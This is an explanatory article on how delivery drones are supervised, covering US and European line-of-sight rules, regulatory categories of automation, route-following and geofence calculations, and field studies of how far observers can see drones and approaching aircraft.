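# Human supervision of autonomous drones, and how line-of-sight rules have limited drone delivery

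## How drone delivery works and why pilots had to see the aircraft

In drone delivery, an aircraft with nobody on board carries a small package, usually from a shop or warehouse to a home a few miles away. The aircraft takes off, follows a route planned by software, releases the package and returns on its own, while a person on the ground watches over the flight and can step in. Wing, one of the main drone delivery companies, says in its safety statement, *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*, that it has made well over a million deliveries.

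For most of the industry's history, aviation law has required someone on the ground to be able to see the drone throughout the flight. People lose sight of a drone within a few hundred metres, so companies needed special permission from the regulator to deliver farther away. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

### One delivery, from order to return

Some of the most detailed public accounts of a delivery flight are in the environmental reviews that the FAA completes before it lets a company fly in a new area. The *Final Environmental Assessment for Wing Aviation, LLC Proposed Drone Package Delivery Operations* (2026) covers a plan for up to 75 launch sites around Houston, Texas. Each site, which Wing calls a nest, occupies part of a shopping-centre car park, holds up to 24 drones on charging pads, and serves addresses within six miles (about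 10 kilometres).

Each drone starts the day by testing its systems in a hover of about a minute, some six feet off the ground. When an order comes in, Wing's planning software picks a drone, plots a route to the address and back, and checks that route for conflicts with other flights, all before takeoff. The drone then rises straight up to 23 feet (7 metres) and hovers for 30 seconds while it picks up the package. It climbs to between 150 and 300 feet (roughly 45 to 90 metres) and cruises at a fixed 59 miles per hour. The edge of the service area is about six minutes away.

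The drone normally flies without anyone steering it. It descends vertically to 23 feet over the customer's yard or driveway, hovers for about another half minute, and lowers the package on a line. It then reels the line in, climbs, flies back at the same height and speed, and lands slowly on its assigned pad, which recharges the battery wirelessly.

Wing's drones can also collect goods from a shop that has no nest. The drone lowers a hook and moves sideways over a Y-shaped stand. The stand's arms guide the hook into a slot, where it catches the package. The FAA expects the pickup to take no more than 90 seconds.

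Other companies follow much the same sequence. The FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* (2026), a nationwide review of drone delivery, divides a typical flight into launch and climb, the outbound leg, delivery, the inbound leg, and landing. At most companies, a crew loads the drone by hand while it is on the ground. The companies differ most in how they deliver the package, which takes between 30 and 90 seconds. Most drones lower it on a tether, some drop it from a low hover, and a few land.

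Three companies recur in what follows. Amazon Prime Air is the drone arm of the online retailer; it delivers within 7.5 miles of each of its hubs and opened sites near Chicago and Boise in October 2026, according to the trade publication DroneXL's *Amazon Prime Air*. Wing is a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and delivers for shops and restaurants. Zipline launches small winged aircraft by catapult to parachute medical supplies to health networks across Africa, and since January 2025 it has also served customers with a second, hovering type, as DroneXL's *Amazon Wants 500 Drone Cities. Washington Cleared the Runway* describes. The FAA's national review gives these figures for the drones they fly to American homes:

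| Company and drone | Maximum takeoff weight | Maximum package weight | Cruise | How the package reaches the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon MK30 | 83.2 lb (38 kg) | 5 lb | 180–377 ft, 67 mph | Drops from a hover at 13 ft |
| Wing Hummingbird 7000W-B | 14 lb (6 kg) | 2.3 lb | 150–300 ft, 59 mph | Comes down on a line from 23 ft |
| Zipline P2 | 63 lb (29 kg) | 8 lb | 150–400 ft, 47 mph | Rides down from 330 ft inside a tethered "droid" that steers itself with a propeller |

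Amazon's drone is about six times as heavy as Wing's smaller model, so it would do more harm if it fell on someone.

### Who takes part

The *operator* is the company responsible for the flights, such as Wing. Its ground crew load packages and look after the drones. The *supervisor* watches over flights and can intervene, for instance by calling a drone back when a thunderstorm builds. In the United States, the supervisor has usually also been the *remote pilot*, the licensed person legally responsible for the flight, though different people can hold the two roles. Wing's pilots complete FAA-approved training before they oversee any flights, and the decisions Wing highlights for them are about local weather and air traffic, not manual steering.

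The supervisor communicates with the drone through the *control link*, a radio or mobile-network connection. It carries commands to the drone, such as an order to abandon a delivery, and sends back reports of the drone's position and condition. Engineers often call it the command and control (C2) link, as do the National Academies. If the link fails, the drone follows routines stored on board, such as flying home.

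The FAA decides who may fly, where, and on what conditions. To expand to another city, a certified delivery company has to apply to amend its operating approval, and the environmental review alone typically takes six to eight months.

Drone delivery also affects people who never agreed to take part, both in the air and on the ground. Delivery drones stay under 400 feet (about 120 metres). Most crewed aircraft spend most of their time well above that, but medical and police helicopters and crop-sprayers also fly that low. The FAA provides no air traffic services to keep drones and these aircraft apart at such heights. Other drones share the airspace too, including those that police and fire departments send ahead to emergencies. Wing gives way to these emergency drones when it knows about them.

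### Why somebody had to look

As a last resort, pilots of crewed aircraft avoid one another by looking out of the window. In the United States, *§ 91.113 Right-of-way rules* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires each person operating an aircraft to keep watch whenever the weather permits "so as to see and avoid other aircraft". This applies equally to airline crews flying on instruments and recreational pilots in small aircraft. A pilot who has to give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft unless "well clear" of it. The section doesn't specify a distance for "well clear", so pilots must judge it by eye.

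See-and-avoid has built-in redundancy when both aircraft have pilots on board, because either pilot can notice the other aircraft and prevent a collision. A drone removes one of those pilots, since US law defines it as an aircraft that nobody on board can step in to control. It is also harder for the remaining pilot to see. A helicopter pilot has a poor chance of spotting something with a five-foot wingspan against roofs and trees.

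When the FAA wrote general rules for small drones in 2016, it relied on a person on the ground to do the watching that a pilot on board would otherwise do. The eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) requires that a person be able to see the drone for the entire flight and that the drone yield to every other aircraft. Pilots of two crewed aircraft would share the duty to avoid each other, but here it falls only on the drone's pilot. The person watching can also tell where the drone is and which way it is heading, and may spot a crane in its path or a child running onto the lawn below.

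*Visual line of sight* is flight in which the remote pilot or an observer can see the drone without binoculars or any other aid except glasses, as when a photographer stands in a garden and films the roof of the house. A *visual observer* helps the remote pilot by watching the drone and the sky around it. For example, a colleague at the far end of a field might call out that a helicopter is approaching. Flight *beyond visual line of sight* (BVLOS) is flight in which nobody responsible for the drone can see it. Most of a Wing delivery to a house five miles from the nest is BVLOS.

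Requiring a pilot to see the drone greatly reduces the area a delivery company can serve from one site. At 59 miles per hour, a drone covers half a kilometre in about 19 seconds. If one person can follow it no farther than that, they can oversee deliveries across about 0.3 square miles. A nest with a six-mile radius serves about 113 square miles, more than 350 times as much. An operator could in principle post observers along its routes, but every delivery would then need several people outdoors watching a drone that doesn't need them to steer it.

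### From single flights to a proposed general rule

American drone delivery began with one-off demonstrations. In July 2015, the start-up Flirtey flew medicines to a temporary clinic in Wise County, Virginia, in the first drone delivery with FAA approval. A year later, it carried a 7-Eleven order to a house in Reno, Nevada. The FAA's Part 107 rules, issued in June 2016, let businesses fly drones weighing less than 55 pounds without individual permission. Businesses could deliver packages under these rules as long as the drone stayed in sight.

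Companies got permission for paid delivery at longer range under Part 135, the rules for on-demand air carriers such as charter companies. In April 2019 the FAA (2019) announced that it had given Wing its first air-carrier certificate for a drone delivery company, for flights in Blacksburg, Virginia. This was a single-pilot certificate, which allowed only one drone flight at a time, according to the law firm Wiley's *UAS Drone Delivery Gets Off the Ground*. That October, the FAA gave the first full certificate to UPS Flight Forward, a UPS subsidiary that was carrying blood and medical samples around a hospital campus in Raleigh, North Carolina. The certificate allowed the company to operate several drones and fly them out of sight (FAA 2019). Wing has since obtained a full certificate too, and by July 2025 eight operators held certificates and approvals for drone delivery.

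Even with a certificate, a delivery company can't fly its drones out of sight without observers until the FAA also releases it from the see-and-avoid rule quoted above. The FAA has granted these releases case by case. Wing, for example, won approval to fly without human observers, first around Dallas and Fort Worth. According to AVweb's *Drone Delivery Service Wing Gets More Flight Freedom*, the company relies instead on ADS-B, a radio broadcast in which aircraft report their positions, and on *detect and avoid*, which refers to sensors and software that find other aircraft and keep the drone away from them.

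In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for routine drone flights out of the pilot's sight. Congress had set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final version. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the text was still under White House review when the deadline passed. The FAA expects the first deliveries under the rule one to two years after its release. Until then, Part 135 remains the only way to carry other people's goods out of sight for pay. The proposal would also change the right-of-way rules so that, in some circumstances, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone. The pilots' association AOPA has objected and wants drones to be able to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts its position.

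The exemptions that companies already hold let them fly drones out of sight, but the FAA still requires the pilot in command to keep the drone clear of any crewed aircraft at all times. The FAA's *Chapter 11. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, part of its manual for pilots, gives the drone's pilot "the ultimate responsibility" for doing so. That pilot may be sitting indoors, miles from a drone that nobody on the operator's staff can see, so the operator needs another way to avoid crewed aircraft.

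## Deciding which tasks the drone does and which the person keeps

A delivery drone's software steers, navigates and lands, but the law holds one person responsible for the whole flight. The operator therefore has to decide which tasks the software may do alone, which ones a person has to watch and which ones a person could take over. These decisions affect how reliable the software must be and what training the supervisor needs. They also affect staffing, because a person who has to watch one drone constantly can't look after many others.

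### The FAA's four categories

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) covers every kind of aircraft, from small private planes to drones, and classifies tasks instead of aircraft. The FAA considers "autonomous aircraft" too broad a term to set requirements by, since the same drone may need no help staying level but a lot of help judging a storm. If a task is too broad, the FAA suggests splitting it. For example, navigation could be split into choosing a route, working out the drone's position and staying on the route.

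Each task then falls into one of four categories:

| Category | Can the automation do the task alone? | Must a person monitor it? | Can a person do the task instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it helps the person do it | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes, while it runs | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, but perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all possible operating conditions | No | No |

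A wind display that helps a supervisor decide whether to launch is assistive automation. If software lands the drone while a person watches, ready to correct it or take over, the landing is supervised. With alternative automation, nobody has to watch, but a person does the task in conditions the software can't handle. Autonomous automation has to handle everything, "since there is no intervention that can be taken for that task".

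An operator that wants one person to look after many drones needs to move tasks from "supervised" to "alternative", so that the person doesn't have to watch constantly. Making a task "autonomous" also removes the human backup, which requires much stronger proof that the software is reliable. The framework calls for stricter proof where a failure could do more harm, but it gives no reliability figures and leaves the details to later work on particular kinds of aircraft. The standards body ASTM publishes a guide, updated in July 2026, with methods for redistributing an aircraft's functions and a shared vocabulary for discussing the result with the certifying authority.

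The FAA also separates *control automation*, such as an autopilot, from *information automation*, which calculates and displays data for the pilot. On a delivery drone, the software that holds altitude is control automation, and the estimate of remaining battery on the supervisor's screen is information automation. A wrong estimate can also bring the drone down if the supervisor relies on it.

### What other regulators mean by "autonomous"

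*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) applies the word "autonomous" to whole operations, meaning those in which the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". Guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, contrasts this with an *automatic* operation, in which the drone follows pre-programmed instructions and the pilot can step in at any time. A delivery made without anyone touching a control is therefore automatic if the pilot could have intervened.

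EASA makes an exception for emergencies, so a flight doesn't count as autonomous just because the control link fails and the pilot can no longer intervene. Guidance from the UK regulator, the CAA (*GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*), applies the same exception to automatic return-to-home flights. Without this exception, an ordinary camera drone would become autonomous whenever its link dropped, and the EU bars autonomous drones from its "open" category, the low-risk class that needs no prior permission. The exception matters less to delivery companies, because flights out of sight already need authorisation in a stricter category that allows both automatic and autonomous operations.

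EASA's public answer *What are the applicability dates under EU regulation 2019/947 and 2019/945?* describes an autonomous drone as one that uses artificial intelligence to cope with unforeseen emergencies without a pilot. A simple drone with no radio receiver, flying a fixed route, would be autonomous under the regulation but not under this description. A very capable drone with a recall button could fit the description without being autonomous under the regulation.

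The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, has been cautious about the word "autonomous". Its *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (2015) defines an "autonomous aircraft" as one that does not allow the pilot to intervene, and an "autonomous operation" as one in which the pilot does not intervene. It notes that neither term has official status. The glossary entry *autonomous aircraft* from ANAC, Brazil's aviation regulator, traces the first definition to a 2011 ICAO circular that excluded fully autonomous flights. A later paper for ICAO's drone panel, the *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Panel (RPASP) Working Paper*, recommended that the panel also exclude them and describe automation by the specific system and task. The FAA has since taken a similar task-based approach.

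JARUS, a group of national regulators that drafts common recommendations for drones, grades each function from 0 to 5. Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues (2023), in *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations*, set out the method. EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation* illustrates the scale with control of airspeed:

- **Level 0:** the pilot works the throttle by hand, with no measurement of airspeed.
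- **Level 1:** a display shows the speed and its limits.
- **Level 2:** the pilot sets a speed, and software adjusts the motors to reach it.
- **Level 3:** software sets the speed while the pilot watches.
- **Level 4:** software sets the speed and alerts the pilot only if the drone breaches a limit.
- **Level 5:** nobody is expected to monitor the speed or intervene.

Levels 3, 4 and 5 correspond roughly to the FAA's supervised, alternative and autonomous categories. JARUS's *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) later combined levels 3 and 4 into one "machine-aided" group to limit the number of airspace classes. That may suit airspace planning, but it obscures the distinction that matters most for staffing, which is that a person has to watch continuously at level 3 but only has to be available at level 4.

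Some engineers object to any scale of autonomy. An article in eVTOL News argues that "autonomous" is a binary term, because a system either performs a given task without supervision or it doesn't. This is a good reason not to call a whole drone "60% autonomous", but a weaker objection to the FAA's categories, which describe what a person must and can do for each task.

The labels diverge even for one ordinary flight. Suppose a drone is cruising towards a house while its supervisor keeps an eye on several flights and steers none of them. Then the link fails and the drone flies home. Applying each definition as written gives these results:

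| Whose terms | Cruising with a working link | Flying home without a link |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, with EASA guidance | Automatic | Still not autonomous |
| ICAO, 2015 manual | Autonomous operation, but not an autonomous aircraft | Autonomous operation |
| Bloch-Hansen and colleagues, for JARUS | Level 4 for navigation | Closest to level 5 |
| FAA | Varies by task | Autonomous for every task in the air |

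RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* classifies a drone that follows a preloaded flight plan with a person as the fallback as level 3, "conditional" automation.

Engineers also disagree with the European regulators about lost links. Bulusu (2022), published by NASA, describes the loss of the link as "rendering the vehicle autonomous". The European definition helps regulators sort operations into legal classes, but Bulusu's usage is safer for drone designers because the software has to finish the flight without help once the link is lost.

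### How a drone follows a route

A *waypoint* is a stored position with a latitude, longitude and height. Planning software turns a delivery route into a list of waypoints joined by lines, and the drone repeats four steps until it arrives.

**Estimating position.** A satellite receiver typically fixes the drone's position several times a second, to within a few metres under open sky. Between fixes, inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation hundreds of times a second, and software uses these measurements to calculate how far the drone has moved. An error in the measured acceleration causes a position error that grows with the square of time, so if the acceleration is off by 0.05 metres per second squared, the position will be wrong by 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute.

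Each satellite fix corrects the drift. The software usually combines the two sources with a *Kalman filter*, which gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. In one dimension, the calculation is:

new estimate = prediction + K × (satellite fix − prediction)

K = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₛ²)

Here σₚ is the typical error of the inertial prediction and σₛ is that of the satellite fix. If they are 2 metres and 4 metres, K is 0.2, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards the fix. The method works badly when the software's figure for either error is wrong. For example, a satellite signal that bounces off a tall building can produce a fix that is far off but looks as good as any other.

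To keep the drone on its route, the software measures how far the drone has strayed sideways from the line between two waypoints and aims for a point further along it. If the drone is 10 metres to the right of the line and the aiming point is 50 metres ahead along it, the drone has to head about 11 degrees to the left of the line's direction. Once the drone is close enough to a waypoint, the software moves on to the next line.

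The drone's software controls its *attitude*, meaning its tilt and heading. A hovering drone moves sideways by tilting, and needs a tilt of about 6 degrees to accelerate at one metre per second squared. A winged drone turns by banking. At 59 miles per hour, the cruising speed of Wing's drones, it needs to bank about 20 degrees to turn with a radius of 200 metres. The software compares the tilt needed with the tilt it measures, and adjusts the motors or control surfaces many times a second.

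**Checking the geofence.** A *geofence* is a boundary in software that the drone may not cross. The software compares the drone's estimated position with the boundary and stops the drone, turns it back or lands it if it gets too close. The EU's *geo-awareness* function only warns the pilot of a likely breach and relies on the pilot to prevent it, which makes it assistive in the FAA's terms.

EU rules also require room for error around the planned flight. The *flight geography* is the airspace where the operator plans to fly. A *contingency volume* surrounds it, and a *ground risk buffer* beyond that covers the land where the drone could come down if it escapes. Under EASA's guidance, if the drone strays into the contingency volume, the pilot should steer it back. If that fails, the pilot should trigger the flight termination system, if there is one, before the drone leaves the contingency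 volume.

The size of these margins depends heavily on whether software or a person reacts. At 59 miles per hour, a drone travels 26 metres every second. It covers 13 metres before it begins to turn if software responds in half a second, but nearly 160 metres if a person needs six seconds to notice the problem, choose a response and send a command. EASA also tells operators to allow for errors in the position estimate, the map and the drone's tracking of the route. If these errors are independent and typically 4, 1 and 3 metres, their combined typical size is √(4² + 1² + 3²), or about 5 metres. The margin has to be several times that, because larger errors will sometimes occur.

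A geofence can't detect an error in the drone's position estimate if it uses the same estimate as the route tracking. If that estimate is off by 30 metres, the boundary is effectively off by 30 metres too. Detecting the error requires a separate source of position, such as a second receiver of a different type or a camera that compares the ground with stored images.

How much a person can change in flight depends on the controls the designer provides. EASA's *UAS.SPEC.010 General provisions* includes a sample form on which applicants describe each flight mode and the variable that controls the aircraft in it, such as position, speed or attitude. Someone flying a camera drone by hand might set its tilt or speed directly. The supervisor of a delivery drone more often gives it a new goal, such as waiting, skipping the delivery, landing somewhere else or returning home, and the software still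 works out the tilt and motor speeds. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would call the person who oversees such flights a *flight coordinator*.

### One delivery, task by task

The table below applies the FAA's categories to a delivery by a drone that lowers packages on a line. Its supervisor watches several flights at once and can pause, divert, recall or land the drone, but has no steering controls. A different design would change some of the table's entries.

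| Task | Category | Reason | What a wrong choice could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the weather is safe | Assistive | Software collects forecasts and wind readings, but a person may notice a storm that they miss | With nobody judging the weather, drones launch into a sudden squall |
| Planning the route | Alternative | Software checks maps and other flights in seconds; a person can close an area or plan around it | If a person must approve every route, they start approving without looking |
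| Keeping the drone level | Autonomous | It takes many corrections a second | If the design relies on a person after a fault, the drone falls before they can act |
| Staying on the route | Autonomous | The supervisor has no steering controls | The operator plans for a manual rescue that nobody can carry out |
| Changing the destination in flight | Alternative | Software can divert a drone with a weak battery; a person can divert it for other reasons | With no manual command, the drone keeps flying towards a house fire |
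| Staying inside the geofence | Autonomous | The drone may be only a second or two from the boundary | If the drone waits for a person, it flies well past the boundary |
| Keeping clear of other aircraft | Alternative or autonomous, depending on the warning time | Some aircraft appear too late for a person to respond | The operator counts on a person who gets the alert too late |
| Checking that the yard is clear | Supervised | The drone can hover while a person looks at the camera picture | With nobody watching, a package lands on a child whom the software failed to detect |
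| Holding still above the yard | Autonomous, even with an abort button | A sideways error can cause a crash within seconds | The operator accepts weaker software because it counts the button as a backup |
| Flying home after the link fails | Autonomous | No command can reach the drone | A drone with no stored plan keeps flying until its battery runs out |

Similar-sounding tasks can belong in different categories. A supervisor can change the drone's destination but can't correct its path along the route, so changing the destination is an alternative task and staying on the route is an autonomous one. If a drone keeps wandering off its route, the supervisor might still save it by recalling it, as long as the fault leaves it able to fly home.

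Human attention limits how many deliveries can have a supervised yard check. A person who spends 15 seconds on each picture can check at most 240 deliveries an hour, with no time for anything else. An operator could instead have software clear most yards and refer only doubtful ones to a person, but the software would then have to recognise reliably which pictures are doubtful.

Hovering above the yard is the hardest task to classify, because the supervisor appears able to override the drone. Suppose the drone is hovering 23 feet (7 metres) above a driveway, five metres from a wall. Satellite signals bounce off a nearby building and shift the position estimate by six metres. The software treats this as drift and moves the drone towards the wall at two metres per second, hitting it after two and a half seconds. If the drone's report and the supervisor's command each take half a second to arrive,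 the supervisor has a second and a half to notice the problem, understand it and press a button.

The supervisor may not notice, because the map on the screen uses the same wrong estimate and shows the drone settling back over the driveway. Only a live camera view would reveal the movement, and the supervisor may be looking at another flight. Pressing "pause" wouldn't help, because the drone would try to hold the wrong position. A command to climb straight up might save it, if it arrived in time.

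Under the EU definition, this flight is probably still automatic, since the pilot has a working link and an abort button. The FAA's stricter definition of supervised automation requires the pilot to be able to "recognize and mitigate" a problem or take over, and this supervisor can do neither in time. The operator should treat the task as autonomous and require the software to detect a bad satellite fix by itself, perhaps by checking it against a downward-facing camera. The operator can keep the abort button for slower problems but shouldn't rely on it in the safety case to prevent this crash.

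A person who can override the drone is a useful backup only if there is enough time before harm for the drone's report to arrive, the person to notice and decide, the command to reach the drone and the drone to respond. A supervisor who sees a thunderstorm 20 minutes away has plenty of time, but one whose drone loses a motor at 23 feet may have about a second before it hits the ground.

### The risks of handing tasks over

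The FAA credits automation with reducing mid-air collisions, loss of control and crashes into terrain. It also lists risks that automation has introduced, including systems so complicated that pilots lose track of which mode they are in. The agency does not assume that full autonomy is inevitable or that automation is always safer, according to Head (2025), who reported on an early presentation of the framework.

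One risk is over-reliance, where a supervisor who has looked at thousands of clear yards stops looking carefully at the next one. The research organisation MITRE (2021) cites Wiener (1987), who placed automation on a scale according to how much of the monitoring and controlling a computer does. Fully manual work brought high workload and fatigue, while leaving nearly everything to computers brought boredom, complacency and "erosion of competence". Giving every task back to the person would therefore bring back the workload and fatigue.

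The FAA also warns that pilots who routinely use automation may not get enough practice to do a task when the automation is unavailable. MITRE reproduces questions for designers, including whether occasional practice maintains manual skills, particularly in pilots who never worked much without automation, and whether pilots perform worse when an equipment failure suddenly forces them to take back control. Both questions come from crewed aviation and apply only partly to drone delivery, because a supervisor with no steering controls has no steering skill to lose on that drone. The supervisor can still forget rarely used commands, or how the software behaves after a fault. The FAA says there is no method for determining which knowledge and skills pilots no longer need, so an operator that shortens training because "the drone flies itself" has little evidence to support that decision.

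The FAA advises against using words such as "teaming" and "assistant" for automation, because they can give people a false idea of what a system can do.

The hardest warning to address concerns events that designers did not foresee. Pilots have traditionally dealt with these, and the FAA says doing so becomes "difficult, or impossible" once their tasks are autonomous. Its definition requires autonomous automation to handle all possible operating conditions, but the agency also lists anticipating the variety of real conditions as a challenge for designers. JARUS offers a partial solution, the *operational design domain*, which is a stated set of conditions in which a function may run. For example, if a drone stays on the ground in strong winds, its software doesn't need to be able to deliver in them.

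Such limits help only while the conditions hold. The FAA notes that aircraft occasionally meet conditions outside their approved boundaries, and that the pilot then has to manage with whatever capabilities are available. For a delivery drone, those are the few commands the designer gave the supervisor. General commands, such as "climb", "wait" and "land here", are valuable because they may help in an emergency nobody planned for. The FAA asks designers to consider what information and controls a pilot would need in unforeseen conditions, and asks designers and operators to watch for such conditions once flights begin.

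## Meeting the line-of-sight rule: what must be seen, and how well people see it

Good screens and commands help a supervisor deal with unexpected problems, but under Part 107, the FAA's rules for small drones, they don't replace looking at the aircraft. The rules list what a person must be able to tell by eye but set no maximum distance, so the permitted range depends on the drone's size, the weather and the person's eyesight.

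### What the pilot and the observer must be able to see

Section 107.31 in the eCFR applies to the remote pilot, anyone else working the controls and the visual observer, if there is one. All of them must be able to see the drone with the unaided eye throughout the flight, in order to:

- know where it is;
- tell its attitude, height and direction of flight;
- watch the airspace for other aircraft and hazards;
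- tell that it isn't endangering people or property.

The crew members don't all have to watch the drone at once. The pilot can look down at a screen while an observer watches, but only if the drone is close enough for the pilot to see it by looking up. Using an observer therefore doesn't extend how far the drone may fly. The FAA's explanation of the 2016 rule, which the law firm Rupprecht Law reproduces, confirms this reading. The FAA also lets operators apply for a waiver of the requirement.

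Section 107.33 requires the pilot and observer to stay in effective communication, scan the airspace and keep track of the drone by direct observation. The FAA's proposal for the rule, also reproduced by Rupprecht Law, let them stand apart and talk by radio. Section 107.35 limits each person to one drone at a time, whether as pilot or observer, so a company with ten drones in the air needs ten pilots. A pilot can't follow a delivery drone by car, because Part 107 bans flying a drone from a moving vehicle while the drone is carrying someone else's property for pay.

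The EU's low-risk open category also requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight. The CAA's *AMC1 Article 2(7) Definitions*, guidance on the UK's version of the regulation, lists two exceptions. A drone in "follow-me" mode may follow its pilot out of sight, and a pilot may fly using video from the drone if an observer is watching it. Neither exception helps a delivery company much, because a drone in follow-me mode stays near its pilot and flying by video still requires an observer who can see the drone.

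### Why a camera view doesn't count

Part 107 excludes cameras by allowing only corrective lenses, and the CAA lists cameras with binoculars and telescopes as equipment that doesn't count as unaided sight. One good practical reason is that a forward-facing camera covers only part of the sky, so an aircraft can approach from behind without appearing on the screen. Another is that the picture can be coarser than human vision. If a camera spreads 1,920 pixels across 90 degrees, each pixel covers 2.8 arc-minutes (an arc-minute is a sixtieth of a degree), while a good eye can resolve about one. A Cessna a mile away would be about eight pixels wide, and most of that width would be thin wing.

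The pilot also loses the picture if the link carrying it fails, which may be when they most need to know where the drone is. Someone looking directly at the drone can still see it.

For some tasks, a camera is better than the eye. A person a kilometre away can't tell whether a child is standing under the drone, but someone watching a downward-facing camera might. The rule allows a camera in addition to direct sight, but not in place of it.

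### How far away a small drone disappears

The distance at which a drone disappears depends on its *angular size*, the angle it takes up in a person's view. For small angles:

distance = width × 3,438 ÷ angle in arc-minutes

If a drone must span about 5 arc-minutes of a person's view to be seen, a drone one metre wide is visible up to about 690 metres away. One person could then oversee about 1.5 square kilometres, or about 0.5% of the 314 square kilometres that a delivery service with a 10-kilometre radius covers.

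The result depends heavily on the angle assumed. *A Review of Research Related to Unmanned Aircraft System Visual Observers* (Williams and Gildea, 2014), written for the FAA, collects several figures. The finest detail a person can resolve is usually estimated at one arc-minute. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, has said that an aircraft must span at least 12 arc-minutes before anyone has a reasonable chance of seeing it. An Australian government report suggested 24 to 36 arc-minutes in poorer conditions.

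| Angle needed | Range for a drone 1 m wide | Area one person could oversee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 arc-minute | 3,440 m | 37 km² |
| 5 arc-minutes | 690 m | 1.5 km² |
| 12 arc-minutes | 290 m | 0.26 km² |
| 36 arc-minutes | 95 m | 0.03 km² |

Field measurements suggest that 5 arc-minutes is optimistic. Williams and Gildea describe experiments by Crognale (2009) with the ScanEagle, a fixed-wing drone with a wingspan of 10 feet (3 metres). In one, 15 observers wearing earplugs looked at the ground until the drone began to approach from one of eight directions, about 1.5 kilometres away, and then searched for it. They found it in 224 of 240 trials, at an average distance of 327 metres. They saw it at 300 metres or more, a distance that would leave about 12 seconds to avoid a collision, in only 118 trials (49%).

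Observers did much better when they knew where to look. In another of Crognale's experiments, they watched the drone fly directly away and lost sight of it at an average of 1,276 metres. When it turned back, they found it again at 898 metres. The drone's wingspan covered an angle of about 8 arc-minutes when observers lost sight of it, 12 when they found it again and 32 when they found it without knowing the direction. The last two are close to the American and Australian figures.

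An observer might see the ScanEagle clearly at 1,000 metres, glance down at a radio and be unable to find it again. For that reason, Williams and Gildea doubted that observers could reliably warn a pilot before losing sight of a drone. They thought the practical limit for smaller drones was probably no more than a quarter of a mile (400 metres).

Part 107 also requires more than seeing a dot in the sky. Rupprecht Law has published a way to calculate the maximum sighting distance, but warns that it covers only knowing the drone's location and watching the airspace. The drone may need to be closer for the pilot to tell which way it is tilted or whether it is endangering someone. At night, Part 107 requires a flashing light visible for three miles. The pilot can use it to locate the drone long after its shape has disappeared, but can tell little from a single light about which way the drone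 is tilted.

### How many observers a 10-kilometre route would need

An operator could try to extend the range by posting observers along the route, each taking over the watch as the drone passes. This practice, called *extended visual line of sight*, requires a waiver of section 107.31 because the pilot can't see the drone for most of the flight.

The number of observers a route needs depends on how far each can see the drone in both directions. An observer who knows where to look could spot an approaching ScanEagle drone at 898 metres and follow it until it is 1,276 metres away on the other side, covering 2,174 metres of the route.

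| Sighting distance used | Route covered per observer | Observers for 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| ScanEagle, known direction | 2,174 m | 5 |
| 5 arc-minutes, drone 1 m wide | 1,375 m | 8 |
| Quarter of a mile each way | 805 m | 13 |
| ScanEagle results scaled down to a drone 1 m wide | 725 m | 14 |
| ScanEagle, unknown direction | 654 m | 16 |

These are averages under test conditions, so a careful operator would post people closer together to allow for haze, trees and buildings. The scaled figure also assumes that a smaller drone has the same shape and contrast as a ScanEagle, but most delivery drones do not.

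The one-drone limit also restricts traffic. At 59 miles per hour, a drone takes about 30 seconds to cross an observer's 805-metre stretch. During that time, the observer may not watch another drone, including one returning from a delivery. Serving every address within 10 kilometres would take more than 600 observers with quarter-mile ranges, even if their circles could cover the area without overlapping. Their wages would be hard to recover from deliveries of a few pounds each.

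### How well observers notice approaching aircraft

An observer must keep the drone in sight and also spot approaching aircraft early enough for the pilot to act. *Validation of Visual Operation Standards for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2023) reports a large field test by ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA.

The team began in New Mexico with eight observers who had no aviation experience. A two-seat light aircraft made 143 runs towards them from varying directions. The observers spotted it at an average distance of 1.14 miles. They spotted it at least a mile away in 57.1% of runs and at least two miles away in 5.6%.

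The main test, in Kansas, had 19 observers and 340 runs. Small four-seat planes flew at 500 feet while a pilot controlled a simulated drone at 400 feet, about 1.25 miles from the observers. The observers called out when they saw the plane, then told the pilot whether the drone should climb, descend or stay at its height. They spotted the plane at an average of 1.67 miles:

| Distance at which observers saw the plane | Share of runs |
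|---|---|
| 1 mile or more | 89.5% |
| 2 miles or more | 22.6% |
| 3 miles or more | 3.3% |

These distances resemble earlier results. In 2017, Vance, Wallace and colleagues asked ten observers to report when they heard and saw a plane approaching a small drone. According to ASSURE, the observers saw the plane at an average of 1.63 miles, with individual sightings from 0.31 to 3.87 miles. In older military experiments, which Williams and Gildea summarise, observers saw aircraft at an average of 1.25 miles when they had to search at least half the horizon. The average rose to 7.5 miles when they knew roughly when the aircraft would arrive and had to search only five degrees.

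Whether a mile is enough depends on how quickly the drone can get out of the way. The Kansas observers needed about 2 seconds to recommend a manoeuvre. In the 37 encounters that the researchers judged closest to ordinary line-of-sight flying, the pilot took another 17 seconds on average to begin it. The drone then took about 22 seconds to reach its new height. In those 41 seconds, the faster of the two planes, flying at about 128 miles per hour, covers 1.46 miles, the same as the average distance at which observers saw it.

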